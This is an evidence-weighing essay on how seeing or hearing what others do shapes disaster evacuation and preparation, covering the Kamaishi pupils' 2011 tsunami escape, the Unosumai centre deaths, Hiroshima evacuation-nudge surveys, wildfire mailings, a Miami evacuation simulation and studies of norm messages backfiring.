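Unosumai, a coastal district of Kamaishi in north-eastern Japan, had about half an hour between the earthquake of 11 March 2011 and the tsunami. Nearly 600 pupils from two neighbouring schools escaped on foot, apparently after a few teenagers started running and others followed. In the same district, about 200 people died after gathering in a public building, where the water rose almost to the ceiling of the upper floor. Many people in both groups went where those around them were going.

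### The run to higher ground

Toyabe (2018), in *The Miracle and Tragedy of Kamaishi*, reconstructs what happened at the schools. When the earthquake struck at 2.46 p.m., pupils at Kamaishi East Junior High School were finishing the day or starting club activities. The deputy head wanted to order an evacuation over the loudspeakers, but the power was out. When he looked outside, members of the football club were already running and shouting that a tsunami was coming. Other pupils gathered in the playground, and teachers told them to follow.

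Next door, the children of Unosumai Elementary School had gone up to the top floor, which was the standard procedure after a strong earthquake, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group's *The "Miracle of Kamaishi"*. At about 3 p.m., staff who had seen the older pupils leave told the children to leave too. Nakajima (2011), in *Years of Disaster Drills Prevents Tsunami Deaths*, summarises a children's newspaper account in which the children saw the older pupils gathering and left without waiting for instructions. In both versions, the school changed its plan after people there saw the older pupils act, but the cue may have worked on a few adults in charge or on several hundred children at once. The tsunami later left a car lodged in the third floor of a school building, so staying upstairs could have killed many of the children.

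By about 3.15 both schools had reached Gozaisho no Sato, a care home one kilometre away that they had used in drills. About a minute later, witnesses saw the tsunami come over the seawall, according to the city's inquiry into the deaths at the Unosumai disaster prevention centre (2014). The care home was outside the flood zone on the hazard map, and the deputy head thought it was safe. But the slope behind it had partly collapsed and pupils were afraid of aftershocks, so everyone set off for a second care facility about 500 metres further on. Older pupils took younger ones by the hand, along with nursery children who had joined them on the way.

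During this second move, the deputy head heard booming behind him, saw the water carrying houses towards them and shouted to the pupils to run. They ran past the second facility and up a steep road to a stone merchant's yard. The water stopped at the foundations of the second facility.

The tsunami also flooded the ground floor of Gozaisho no Sato. Staff there had seen the pupils leave for higher ground and had taken this as a sign of danger. They had moved several elderly residents up two floors, to a level the residents could reach, and all of them survived.

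Japan for Sustainability (2013) reports that the pupils' flight also led many local residents to evacuate. A photograph taken during the escape shows residents behind the children, but it can't show whether those residents would have left anyway, and nobody seems to have counted them.

### What the survival figures count

Accounts of Kamaishi often give a survival rate of 99.8%, which covers elementary and junior high pupils across the whole city. Of these pupils, 2,911 escaped and five died, according to the Consulate-General of Japan in Atlanta's *Disaster Management Education in Kamaishi*. The five had been absent from school or had already gone home. The tsunami overwhelmed three of the city's 14 schools, as The Japan Times reported in *Students credit survival to disaster preparedness drills* (2011). The rate therefore includes many children whose schools the water never reached.

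Even so, about 1,145 of Kamaishi's roughly 40,000 people, or 2.9%, died or went missing, compared with only 0.17% of the pupils. Some of this difference must come from age and the time of day, since most pupils could run and many were still with their teachers.

The Unosumai escape involved far fewer children. MSN Sankei News, in *Students all safe thanks to disaster reduction education* (2011), reported that the two schools had 361 and 222 pupils enrolled. A few pupils were not at school that afternoon, but everyone who fled with the schools survived.

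### The duty to run first

Toshitaka Katada, a disaster researcher at Gunma University, had advised Kamaishi's board of education since 2004. He taught three principles, which the Embassy of Japan in Israel's *Disaster Management Education in Kamaishi* translates as "Don't believe in preconceived ideas," "Do everything you can" and "Take the leadership in evacuation." The first includes not relying on hazard maps. Under the third, pupils are meant to give everyone else a social cue to evacuate.

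Yamori (2012) reports in *Revisiting the concept of "tsunami tendenko"* that children hesitate when Katada tells them to flee first. Katada then explains that other people find it easier to leave once somebody has, so by saving themselves the children will help to save those around them. In the threshold model's terms, he was trying to train people with a threshold of zero, who leave even if nobody else has. Katada and Kanai (2016), in *The School Education to Improve the Disaster Response Capacity*, call this kind of teaching "attitude-oriented" and contrast it with lessons that mainly frighten children or give them facts.

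Katada drew on an older saying from this coast, "tsunami tendenko", that each person should flee at once without waiting for anyone, even a parent or child. The tsunami historian Fumio Yamashita made it widely known with a story about his own family. Yamashita was the youngest son and in his third year of school when the 1933 tsunami came, and his father ran without taking his hand. Whenever Yamashita's mother reproached his father for this, his father answered that it was tendenko.

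Yamori finds four meanings in the phrase "tsunami tendenko", though it sounds like only a rule for saving oneself. The first is that people are responsible for their own lives. The second is that people who run warn those who see them, an idea later used in messages in Hiroshima.

The third meaning is the trust that families build beforehand. A mother at home can't easily run if she thinks her son is waiting for her at school, and he can't easily run if he thinks she is coming to fetch him. Each has to believe that the other will run, and that the other believes the same of them. This is a form of payoff interdependence, because running is a much better choice for the mother if her son is running too. Many Kamaishi parents did escape without looking for their children, believing that they would evacuate on their own, according to the Government of Japan (2013). Yamori's fourth meaning concerns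 the aftermath. If a grandmother always said that everyone should run, her grandchild may feel a little less guilty for having survived her.

Tendenko does little for people who can't run, or for those who feel bound to help them. Cabinet Office interviews in coastal villages (2012) describe six volunteer firefighters who died trying to bring out one bedridden person. Yamori counts 254 volunteer firefighters among the dead in the three worst-hit prefectures and doesn't think any simple rule can resolve the conflict between fleeing and helping.

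### What survivors said made them leave

In July 2011, Japan's Cabinet Office and two other agencies interviewed 870 evacuees in the same three prefectures. A supplementary analysis of the interviews found that 57% had left as soon as the shaking stopped. Another 31% had done something else first, and 11% were still doing something else when the tsunami closed in.

Yamori reports that the most common reason people gave for first thinking of leaving was that the strong shaking made them expect a tsunami. After that, 20% said that family or neighbours had suggested leaving. About as many people named seeing neighbours leave (15%) as named seeing or hearing the official tsunami warning (16%).

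These percentages are based on 763 answers, exactly the number of people in the first two groups, so they seem to exclude those who fled with the water close behind them. They also exclude the dead. The 15% is hard to interpret too, because people often fail to notice that others have influenced them. The larger Cabinet Office survey of 11,400 residents (2012) grouped triggers under four headings: people's own initiative, the major tsunami warning, calls from others and past experience. It had no separate heading for the sight of others leaving. Describing an evacuation by a single trigger may also be too simple. *Revealing complex tsunami evacuation process patterns induced by social interactions* identified 16 major patterns of movement in 101 interviews from the city of Ishinomaki.

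When asked about a hypothetical tsunami, people gave similar answers, but in larger shares. In a survey in Kesennuma after a 2003 earthquake, 73.1% said they would try to evacuate if neighbours or neighbourhood officers urged them to, and 64.1% if they saw neighbours evacuating. Only 40.6% said they would after a tsunami warning on television or radio. But few people had evacuated after the 2003 earthquake, so these intentions are a poor guide to how many people would evacuate.

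Better evidence comes from the town of Owase, where Katada studied evacuation after two earthquakes on one night in 2004. Both times, the harbour district of Minato had the highest evacuation rate. Nakai, which doesn't touch the sea, came second, ahead of the town's other coastal districts. Katada attributed this to Nakai's residents seeing people from Minato pass through on the way to their refuge. Shared danger can't easily explain Nakai's high rate, because the other coastal districts were more exposed. But people on the route to a refuge also live closer to it, which by itself makes leaving easier.

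Sugiman and Misumi published more direct evidence in 1988, from an experiment in an underground shopping street where nobody was in real danger. Some guides shouted directions and pointed to the exit. Others said nothing to the crowd, asked one or two people nearby to follow them, and walked out. The second method usually cleared the area more efficiently because people nearby joined the small group as it moved.

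Other people can also delay an escape. Among the 361 evacuees in the 2011 interviews who had not left at once, 22% had gone home first, 21% had gone to find or fetch family members, and 13% had been checking that relatives were safe. Only 11% said they had delayed because earlier earthquakes had brought no tsunami. The company Weathernews asked survivors about themselves and about people close to them who had died. By their accounts, 23% of the survivors and 60% of the dead had gone back into danger after reaching safety, and the dead had most often done so to look for family. Yamori warns that grief affects such answers. Of the survivors, 59% said they had made no preparations for a tsunami, but survivors said this of only 16% of the dead.

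### Why the pupils got away

The strength of the shaking explains why the first runners fled better than it explains why the elementary school later followed. The school shook just as hard, but it first sent its pupils upstairs. According to every account, the staff changed their minds about a quarter of an hour later because they saw the older pupils running.

Seeing the older pupils leave probably had more effect on staff because the two schools had practised evacuating together, and it may have reminded them of a plan they already had. Training also seems to have helped where there was no example to follow. At Kamaishi Elementary School, near the port, most pupils had left for the day when the earthquake struck, and all of them survived. This also suggests that the children's survival across the city didn't depend entirely on teachers' decisions, although in Unosumai teachers seem to have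 directed most of the pupils.

The terrain helped too. Katada says the slopes behind the schools were too steep for a large group, but a road led to safe ground about two kilometres away. On a wide coastal plain, pupils who left just as promptly might have had nowhere high enough to run to.

Most likely, training and the shaking started the junior high pupils running, and the sight of them prompted the elementary school to evacuate in time. Nobody can test this by comparing the school with a similar one that had no junior high pupils running nearby. Much of the story also comes from people with a stake in it. Toyabe's account of the escape relies on a newspaper report and on the website of Katada, who had spent years teaching these children.

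Katada rejects the name "the miracle of Kamaishi". In an essay for Wedge (2011), he credits the children's survival to what they had learned at school. Pupils and staff at the junior high school feel that the word "miracle" makes their survival sound incidental, according to JAMCO's *The "Miracle" of Kamaishi* (2011). Yamori would like the conflicts that Katada and others had to work through to get as much attention as the result. The name is also awkward for a district where so many other people died.

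### Waiting together at Okawa

At Okawa Elementary School in Ishinomaki, 74 of the 108 pupils died, as did 10 teachers, according to FRIDAY DIGITAL's *14 Years After the Ōkawa Elementary Tragedy*. Pupils and staff had stayed on the school grounds for most of the roughly 50 minutes before the tsunami arrived, although there was a hill just behind the school.

The shared delay at Okawa was deadly, but it is weak evidence that people delayed because they were copying each other, even though it resembles the inaction in the smoky-room experiment. Children in a playground stay where their teachers tell them to, whatever they think of the danger, and too few of the adults survived to say what each had privately believed. The bereaved families' court victory, which became final in 2019, rested on a different failure. According to FRIDAY DIGITAL, the courts found that the school and the city's board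 of education had unlawfully failed to take proper precautions beforehand.

### Following people to the wrong place

The Unosumai disaster prevention centre was a two-storey building 1.2 kilometres from the shore and only 4.3 metres above sea level. The city had designated four tsunami refuges in the district, including a shrine about 550 metres from the centre. The centre was meant to house people after a disaster and to serve as an immediate refuge from floods and landslides, but not from tsunamis. Residents could hardly have guessed from its name that it was not a tsunami refuge. The city had chosen the name partly because it could borrow more easily for disaster-prevention buildings.

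People had also practised going to the centre. They had complained of the cold at the outdoor refuges, so neighbourhood leaders who wanted better attendance moved part of the tsunami drill into the centre, with the city's agreement. On 3 March 2011, 101 people came, more than went to the shrine or the temple. Some leaders later said they had meant the centre to be used only for practice.

Eight days later, two neighbourhood leaders went round telling people to go to the centre. Many residents walked there with family and neighbours, without much hurry, and witnesses saw staff welcoming them in. Some people were still sitting on benches outside when somebody shouted that the tsunami had come. The inquiry estimated that 241 people were inside, of whom 34 survived. The total is uncertain because the inquiry started with the dead and missing from nearby streets and removed only those who had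 definitely been elsewhere. In 2012 the city estimated that 163 people were inside, including the same 34 survivors.

Most of the survivors whose reasons the inquiry records thought the centre was the official refuge, so the drills could have brought them there even if they had seen nobody else on the way. But three survivors had reasons to go elsewhere. One man thought high ground was safer but went to the centre because he was with other people. A woman knew it was not a tsunami refuge but went because many people had gathered there. Another woman knew that the shrine was the refuge, but she had used the centre in drills and felt safe because everyone was there. As in an information cascade, these three set aside what they knew and followed a crowd that knew less. The crowd was there largely because of the drills, which were not evidence of whether the centre would flood.

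The first official warning probably contributed as well, because it was for a three-metre tsunami and the seawall was 6.4 metres high. Forecasters raised the figure to ten metres or more only at 3.30, after the water had arrived. The inquiry concluded that the deaths were avoidable and that the city bore heavy responsibility. In 2017 a district court rejected claims by two bereaved families, finding that the city had not misled residents about the centre. One family appealed and settled in 2018.

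Research on hurricanes and fire alarms mostly examines whether people leave, but the people in the centre had left their homes, many of them early enough to reach the shrine. Someone who follows a neighbour copies the destination as well as the decision to go. Early leavers therefore need to know where to go, and a drill should end at the place people would use in a real disaster. Families may also need to agree on a destination. Okada and Yamori, in the *Journal of Disaster Information Studies* (2025), treat agreement on evacuation sites and on how to behave as part of the trust that tendenko requires.

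The pupils could have made the same mistake by staying at Gozaisho no Sato. They had practised going there, hundreds of people were standing there by 3.15, and the deputy head believed the water would not reach it. The pupils moved on because the slope behind it looked dangerous.

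## What happens when people are told what others do to prepare

Officials can tell thousands of households at once what other people are doing, though they can rarely arrange for people to see their neighbours running, as residents of Kamaishi did. Researchers study the effect of such information in three ways, and the results are easy to confuse.

In a field trial, researchers send different messages to randomly chosen households and record what the households then do, such as whether they clear brush around the house. In a randomized survey, researchers also assign the messages at random but only ask people what they would do. In a correlational study, like the hurricane surveys, they send no messages and only check whether people who think their neighbours have prepared are better prepared themselves.

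Field trials on other subjects have found that information about others can change behaviour. Ohtake describes a British trial in which telling people with unpaid tax that most others pay on time helped. Field trials of such messages are very rare in disaster research. The only clear completed example, an American mailing about wildfire, recorded visits to a website but not work on people's homes. A trial in Oregon was meant to measure that work. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned evacuation messages during a real storm.

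### Six messages in Hiroshima

The most detailed evidence comes from a randomized survey in Hiroshima Prefecture, in western Japan, where the heavy rains of July 2018 left 114 people dead or missing. The prefecture had run a large campaign to teach residents about disasters. Between 2015 and 2018, the share of residents who had checked their shelter and the route to it rose from 13.2% to 57.2%, yet only 0.74% evacuated during the 2018 rains.

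Ohtake, Sakata and Matsuo (2020), in *Nudges for Early Evacuation in Heavy Rain*, looked for a more effective message. (A nudge changes how a choice is presented but leaves people's options and financial incentives alone.) One approach, based on the British tax letters, was to tell people that most of their neighbours had already evacuated, or that they were the only ones who hadn't. Both statements would have been false, because more than 99% of residents stayed at home. Telling people the true figure might have discouraged the few who were thinking of leaving.

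In February and March 2019 the researchers mailed questionnaires to 10,000 adults in the prefecture, and 5,598 replied. Each questionnaire described an imaginary downpour and included one of six randomly assigned messages. It then asked what the person would do if the authorities issued an evacuation advisory. People could choose to go to a shelter, go somewhere else safe, move to a safer part of their home, or not evacuate.

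| Message | What it told people | Would go to a shelter | Would leave home for a shelter or elsewhere | Would not evacuate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence, as a gain | Most past evacuees left because people around them were leaving; if you leave, you save lives | 35.7% | 65.0% | 12.7% |
| Influence, as a loss | The same, but if you don't leave, you put lives at risk | 39.5% | 74.2% | 9.6% |
| Identification | Leave early; if you must stay, wear something that identifies you, as you may die | 31.3% | 60.2% | 17.6% |
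| Supplies, as a gain | You can get food and blankets at the shelter | 32.6% | 55.4% | 21.9% |
| Supplies, as a loss | You may not get food or blankets if you don't go to the shelter | 33.6% | 60.2% | 17.4% |
| Standard | Heavy rain causes disasters every year; learn about them and be ready to judge and act | 23.2% | 51.2% | 22.0% |

The paired messages tested loss aversion, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. As expected, the loss version did better in both pairs. After adjusting for other differences between the groups, Ohtake and colleagues estimated that the loss version of the influence message raised the share choosing a shelter by about 15 percentage points, and the gain version by about 11. Kitano and Otake (2022), in *The Heterogenous Effects of Nudges to Promote Early Evacuation*, reanalysed the experiment and found that the original estimates were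 two to four points too low, though the loss version still ranked first.

Some of this effect probably has nothing to do with other people. The prefecture's standard message never mentions evacuation, and even the offer of food and blankets raised the share choosing a shelter by more than nine points. The gain version of the influence message raised that share by only three points more than the offer did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The influence messages had a clearer advantage in the share who would leave home at all, though the offer of food and blankets at a shelter gave people no reason to evacuate elsewhere, such as to a relative's house.

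Hiroshima Prefecture adopted the gain version even though the loss version had the larger effect. Ohtake and colleagues worried that the loss version would make people feel to blame if a neighbour died. When they later asked respondents about the messages, 17% said they felt peer pressure from the loss version and 11% felt repelled by it, compared with 8% and 3% for the gain version.

### Telling people that others will follow them

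The influence messages don't report a descriptive norm about evacuating. In a city of 100,000 people where 0.74% evacuate, 740 leave and 99,260 stay. If 400 of the 740 left because they saw others leaving, a message that most evacuees followed somebody else is true, although the norm in the city is overwhelmingly to stay. Officials can therefore use the message honestly where hardly anybody leaves.

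The Hiroshima message also differs from a norm message in asking people to set an example rather than follow one. In the threshold model, a message that most neighbours have left tells people that enough others have gone for them to go too, while the Hiroshima message gives them a reason to go before that point. Ohtake and colleagues compare it to Katada's instruction to the children of Kamaishi to be the first to evacuate. The Hiroshima message appeals to altruism, so a person could respond to it without taking anyone's behaviour as evidence of danger or caring what the neighbours think.

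If this is how the message works, it should have less effect on people who already know that others follow them. The gain version raised the share choosing a shelter by 5 percentage points among people who had urged others to evacuate in the past, and by 14 points among everyone else. This difference fits the explanation, but only about a fifth of respondents had urged others to leave, and the difference could be due to chance.

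The evidence for the claim in the message is weaker than its wording suggests. *Testing Early-Evacuation Messages in an Online Survey* (Kitano and Ohtake, 2022) cites a study of a 2016 typhoon in which more than half of evacuees in some districts left because other people called on them to. That finding covers only some districts, and a direct appeal from a neighbour is a stronger prompt than seeing one drive away.

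### Eight months later

In November 2019 the researchers wrote to the same people again, and 4,254 replied. This time the researchers asked what people had done as well as what they intended to do, which makes the follow-up the closest research on these messages has come to a field trial.

People who had read the gain version of the influence message in March were somewhat better prepared than those who had read the standard one. About 70% had stored at least three days' food and water, compared with 65%, and 76% had an emergency kit, compared with 71%. They were also about four percentage points more likely to say they would leave under an evacuation advisory. The loss version, which had done best in March, had weaker effects on most of these measures.

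It would be surprising if two sentences in a questionnaire had such large and lasting effects. Ohtake reports five outcomes, chosen from a longer list of questions, on which at least one message had a significant effect. Comparing five messages with the standard one on five outcomes makes 25 comparisons, and about one would normally be significant at the 5% level even if no message worked. The gain version did better on most of the measures, which is harder to attribute to chance, but the measures aren't independent, since people who store water also tend to own torches. On the other hand, Hiroshima had begun using the gain version in public by then, and about 40% of people in every group recognised it. The comparison could therefore understate its effect, because the other groups had been exposed to the same message.

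The messages made no detectable difference to early evacuation. Since June, 1,882 of 4,214 respondents had received an alert of level 3 or higher on Japan's five-level scale, but only 101 people, or 2.4% of all respondents, had left home in advance. With about 700 people per message, the survey had a good chance of detecting an effect only if a message at least doubled that rate. There had also been no disaster on the scale of 2018, and level 3 is mainly a signal for older people and others who need more time to leave, so many of those who stayed may have been right to. The result is therefore weak evidence of what the messages would do in a severe flood. It does show that intentions and behaviour can differ widely, since more than half of the people in every group had said in March that they would leave home under an advisory.

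### Repeating the experiment

In June 2022 Kitano and Ohtake tested the gain version on a national sample of 4,582 people aged 20 to 65. The basic message again said only that rain causes disasters and that people should judge and act correctly. Of the people given that message, 33.0% said they would go to a shelter, compared with 39.6% for the influence message and 37.8% for a message about regretting not having left. After correction for the number of comparisons, only the influence message differed reliably from the basic one. Unlike in Hiroshima, it did not reduce the share who said they would not evacuate at all.

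The fourth message was meant to convey a social norm. Kitano and Ohtake still couldn't say that most people evacuate, so they told people that their local schools had closed because of the rain. 28.5% chose a shelter, about five points fewer than with the basic message, while more people planned to shelter at home. The drop was significant in the main statistical model but not after the correction for multiple comparisons. If real, it is a boomerang effect, in which a message moves behaviour in the opposite direction to the one intended.

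Kitano and Ohtake suggest that people may have stayed home to wait for their children. This is a poor test of descriptive norms, because a school closure is a social cue from one kind of organization and not a report of what most households do. The result is still a reason for caution about the hurricane surveys, in which people who saw businesses close were more likely to leave. People can take a closure as a sign of danger and still decide to stay home.

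Kitano and Ohtake also found that the influence message raised the share of working women choosing a shelter by about 12 percentage points but had no clear effect among men. They had not set out to test a firm prediction about these groups, so they treat the differences as hypotheses.

Oikawa (2022), in *A Second Re-examination of the Hiroshima Nudge*, tested whether the messages influence the people who need to evacuate. In a survey of 1,800 people, half read that hazard maps and past experience showed their home was probably safe, and half that it was probably in danger. Each then read the standard message or one of the two influence messages. Which message they read significantly affected plans to leave among people told their home was probably safe (*p* = 0.049), but not among those told it was probably in danger (*p* = 0.069). Oikawa concluded that the messages can't be expected to have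 much effect on people in danger and may lead others to evacuate unnecessarily.

That conclusion relies too heavily on the usual significance cut-off of 0.05. The two groups were the same size and the two results are nearly identical, so the messages probably had a similar, weak effect in both. Similarly, in Ohtake and colleagues' own data, the gain version raised the share choosing a shelter by about 12.5 percentage points both among people who needed to evacuate and among those who didn't. Oikawa is right to worry about the second group, because a message that persuades both groups equally will lead some people to leave safe homes and travel through heavy rain. But, as Oikawa points out, it may also reach people who wrongly believe their homes are safe.

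### Letters about wildfire

*Developing Behavioral and Evidence-Based Programs for Wildfire Risk Mitigation* (2020) reports a trial in which researchers mailed letters to more than 4,500 homeowners, inviting them to look up their property's wildfire risk on a personal webpage. Some letters were basic, some included personal information and some compared the homeowner with others. About one in eight homeowners visited their page, and the type of letter made no significant difference.

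If equal numbers of homeowners received each type of letter, the trial had a good chance of detecting a difference of three or four percentage points. It could have missed a smaller effect, and even one extra visit per hundred letters might justify adding a sentence that costs almost nothing. A further analysis of what seems to be the same mailing did find that response was about six points higher when the comparison showed that the neighbouring properties were on average at low or moderate risk. This result is hard to weigh, because an effect that appears only for some versions of a comparison is more likely to be a fluke.

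The comparison was also indirect. Homeowners learned how risky the neighbouring properties were, which depends partly on what the neighbours have done and partly on slope, vegetation and building materials. They might have attributed a low risk rating to their neighbours' preparations, or only to favourable land. Also, homeowners who visited the webpage did not necessarily go on to clear any brush.

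*Wildfire Risk and Self-Protective Investment*, a preregistered trial scheduled for Oregon in spring 2023, has a better design. A local fire district offered free home inspections. If it had enough staff, it would randomly choose some of the households that accepted and tell their neighbours that a home in the area was using the district's wildfire safety services. The researchers planned to measure how much safer properties became, using a state checklist and aerial or satellite images.

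Such a trial would largely avoid the reflection problem, but it would not show why people responded. A letter about a neighbour's inspection also reminds people that free inspections are available, so the fairest comparison would be with a letter that offers the same service without mentioning the neighbour. Because the letter describes only one household's action, even a large effect would not show that people respond to hearing what most households do.

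There seem to be no comparable trials for flood protection or earthquake preparation. The nearest evidence on floods is Hu's study of insurance, but the households in it heard from distant friends, not from an official telling them what others do. Messages about others could matter more for these preparations than for evacuation, because a family can see a neighbour's car leave but can't see whether the neighbour has insurance, three days' water or a bolted foundation.

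### People who think their neighbours prepare

Correlational studies are much more common, and they usually find that people who think others prepare are better prepared themselves. *Meta-analyses of factors motivating climate change adaptation behaviour* (van Valkengoed and Steg, 2019) pooled 106 studies from 23 countries and compared 13 possible motives for preparing. Descriptive norms were among the four most strongly associated with preparing. The others were negative feelings about the hazard, people's confidence that they could act, and their belief that acting would work. Knowledge and past experience, which campaigns often focus on, were less strongly associated with it.

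*Homeowner wildfire risk mitigation, community heterogeneity, and fire adaptedness* found that the only consistent predictor of how much defensible space a home had (the area around it cleared of fuel) was how much the neighbouring properties had. Neighbours may copy each other, but the pattern could also arise because they share terrain, local rules and perhaps a contractor. Clearing land also achieves less when the property next door is full of dry brush, which could discourage people from doing it. A third of the people in the study thought that a neighbour was increasing their risk.

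Dickinson, Brenkert-Smith and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the danger that neighbours' land creates from the effect of the example that neighbours set. In their online experiment in western Colorado, people chose whether to reduce their wildfire risk in imaginary neighbourhoods. The results contrast with those of important observational studies. The choices were hypothetical, but the disagreement is a good reason not to treat similarities between neighbouring properties as proof that people copy each other.

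Kitano and Ohtake's survey shows the same difficulty for evacuation. After adjusting for other factors, people who thought that those around them would evacuate quickly (a descriptive norm) were about 15 points more likely to choose a shelter. Those who thought that others wanted them to evacuate (an injunctive norm) were about 10 points more likely. Both kinds of norm seem to matter, but the researchers randomly assigned only the messages, not the beliefs. Someone who has already decided to leave may well expect sensible neighbours to do the same, which could explain the entire 15-point difference.

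Conversation may also prompt people to prepare. CU Boulder's *One safety step sparks another* describes a study of household surveys from 25 communities in the western United States. People who had talked about wildfire with neighbours or professionals tended to have done more to prepare for evacuation. Grant Webster, an economist who worked on the study, suspects that many unprepared households don't think about wildfire. This could also explain the link with conversation, since people who think about wildfire have more reason to talk about it.

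Newer reviews have not settled how people respond when told what others do to prepare. *Multi-Hazards and Household Preparedness Planning* (Gilmour, McGowran and colleagues, 2025) analysed 138 studies of household preparedness. Only 18% of the case studies came from low- and middle-income countries, so findings about norms may not apply where households share more of what they own. The review also notes the influence of the theory of planned behaviour, which explains people's intentions by their attitudes, their sense of control and social norms. The norm in that theory is usually what a person thinks others expect, which is closer to an injunctive norm than a descriptive one. Studies based on the theory may therefore provide little evidence about the effect of telling people what others do.

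### Simulated residents of Miami

A computer simulation can test many messages without waiting for a hurricane. Walling, Desens and colleagues (2026), in *Digital twin simulations of theory-driven crisis messaging during hurricane evacuations*, built a model of Miami-Dade County in Florida with 222 simulated residents. They gave the residents ages, incomes and flood risks based on real data, along with obstacles such as pets or a lack of transport. Each resident received one of 16 messages and decided whether to leave. The program erased any memory of that message before sending another.

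Among residents who received only a notice of a hurricane watch, 0.9% (two people) evacuated. Adding either a statement that the neighbours were leaving or a frightening description of the storm left the rate at 0.9%. Evacuation averaged 1.2% for messages about how to leave safely and 12.3% for messages that combined fear with practical help. It averaged 15.4% when those combined messages also mentioned a social norm, but the difference between 12.3% and 15.4% was not statistically significant.

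Most of the messages that Walling and colleagues call "subjective norm" messages state a descriptive norm, for instance that everyone else is leaving. The most successful message overall, at 21.6%, instead stated an injunctive norm, that the community was counting on everyone to act quickly.

These percentages largely follow from rules the researchers wrote. Each simulated resident leaves if their score is high enough. The score rises with perceived threat, confidence in being able to leave safely, and perceived social norms, and falls with obstacles such as cost. Walling and colleagues decided beforehand which beliefs each message would strengthen, and they gave norms less weight than threat and confidence because earlier research suggested that norms matter less.

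Such rules can make norms appear useless alone and mildly helpful in combination, regardless of how real people behave. In an invented example, residents leave when their score reaches 10, and fear adds 4 points, practical help adds 4 and a norm adds 2. A resident who starts at 3 stays after any single message, which brings the score to at most 7, but leaves after fear and help together, which bring it to 11. A resident who starts at 1 reaches only 9 with fear and help, and needs the norm as well to leave.

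The simulation therefore shows what its assumptions imply, which is useful if researchers later compare the results with real behaviour. It can't show that norm messages fail in real hurricanes, or that they work only alongside fear and practical help. Walling and colleagues did not fit the model to any past evacuation, and they recommend doing so. A rough comparison with Hurricane Irma is discouraging, because 33% of Florida smartphone users in places with no evacuation order left home, whereas fewer than 1% of the simulated residents left after the plain notice. Real people also had days of forecasts and news coverage, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is very large.

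The simulated residents also couldn't see one another. Walling and colleagues left this out to isolate the effect of the wording, and they expect that norm messages would work better if residents could watch their neighbours leave. But seeing the neighbours could also make the messages less effective. When the program told residents that everyone else was leaving, 220 of the 222 stayed, and a real family could have seen from the window that the message was false.

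## When saying that few people prepare backfires

When most people don't prepare for emergencies, officials often report how few do. A county might announce that only one household in five has an emergency plan. The county intends this as a warning, but residents also learn that having no plan is normal. A family that felt a little guilty about not preparing may now feel relieved. If fewer people make plans as a result, the announcement has had a boomerang effect.

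The effect of saying that few people prepare should depend on how many people the audience thought had prepared. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a family's chance of making a plan rises or falls by 3 percentage points for every 10-point rise or fall in its estimate of how many others have one. If a town announces that 20% of families have a plan, a family that had guessed 50% becomes 9 points less likely to make one, and a family that had guessed 10% becomes 3 points more likely. The figure may also frighten people, since a town where hardly anyone is ready will cope badly with an earthquake. If fear adds 4 points in both cases, the first family ends up 5 points less likely to make a plan and the second 7 points more likely. The same announcement could therefore do harm in one town and good in another.

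### Stolen wood in Arizona

The best-known evidence comes from Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona, where some visitors pocket pieces of fossilised wood. The park's signs warned that visitors took 14 tons a year, mostly a small piece at a time. Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006), in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, suspected that such signs made stealing look normal. Over five weekends, they placed marked pieces of wood along three paths used by 2,655 visitors and rotated four signs among the entrances.

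| Wording of the sign | Type of norm | Pieces laid out | Share stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many past visitors have removed wood | Descriptive | 240 | 7.92% |
| The vast majority of past visitors have left the wood | Descriptive | 300 | 5.00% |
| Please leave the wood in the park | Injunctive | 300 | 5.33% |
| Please don't remove the wood | Injunctive | 300 | 1.67% |

Visitors stole significantly more under the first sign than under the other three combined (4.00%), but much of that gap exists because they stole so little under the last sign. The fairest test of a descriptive norm compares the two signs about past visitors, and chance could explain the difference between them (*p* = 0.17). Visitors took only 55 pieces, and one person could take several, so the usual statistical tests probably make the results look more certain than they are.

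The experiment also had a sign on every path. According to a caption in a Macmillan textbook, visitors took more wood with the sign about past thefts than with no sign, but the 2006 paper doesn't include that comparison. Its results show that this kind of sign may work worse than other signs, but not whether it works worse than having no sign.

Park managers kept their signs anyway. Visitors had told rangers that hearing about the scale of the thefts would make them less likely to steal. Visitors may be poor judges of this, since Nolan and colleagues found that people tend to underrate how much others influence them.

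### Electricity in California

Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007), in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, tested the boomerang effect more directly. They read the electricity meters of 290 households in San Marcos, California, and left notes on the doors. Each note gave the household's electricity use, its neighbours' average use and some tips on saving energy. On a random half of the notes, the researchers also drew a happy face if the household had used less than average or a sad face if it had used more.

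| Household's starting use | Note | Change in the first week (kWh a day) | Change over the next three weeks (kWh a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below average | Average only | +0.89 | +0.98 |
| Below average | Average and happy face | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| Above average | Average only | −1.22 | −1.03 |
| Above average | Average and sad face | −1.72 | −1.23 |

Low users who learned only the average raised their use by about 9% in the first week. Schultz and colleagues concluded that learning the average had led them to use more, and that the happy face, a sign of approval, had prevented this increase among the low users who also saw it.

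The rise may have another explanation. Some households use little electricity in a given fortnight because they are away or the weather suits them, and their use would go up afterwards even without a note. High users would tend to come down for similar reasons. Every household in the experiment received a note, so there is no untreated group to show how much of the change would have happened anyway.

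The faces are a cleaner test because the researchers assigned them at random. In the first week, low users' consumption rose by 0.65 kWh a day less with a happy face than without one. By a rough calculation from the published figures, chance could easily explain this difference (*p* of about 0.15). Over the next three weeks, the difference was 0.88 kWh a day and just significant (*p* of about 0.04). Approval seems to have helped, but it may have worked by lowering use that was going to rise anyway.

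The result is also hard to apply to disasters. A household with ten days' water might let its supply run down on learning that the average is three, much as the low users did. But a household that already has an evacuation plan is unlikely to abandon it because few others have one. The greater worry is people who are still deciding whether to make a plan, and neither experiment included a close equivalent to them.

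### Tests on disaster preparation

There are few direct tests of whether telling people that few others prepare for disasters makes them less likely to prepare. No one seems to have told this to randomly chosen households, told others nothing, and then checked which households prepared.

Two preregistered experiments on preparing for natural disasters tested a fairly similar question. Among 262 Americans, descriptive norms only encouraged preparation. Among 329 Japanese participants, the effect depended on attitudes, and the norms discouraged people who already disliked the idea of preparing. The researchers' explanation is that any figure below 100% also reveals that some people don't prepare. Someone who resents storing water can hear that 80% of households do it and identify with the other 20%. If so, even a high figure can backfire with some people, though the American result is a reason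 not to assume that this is common.

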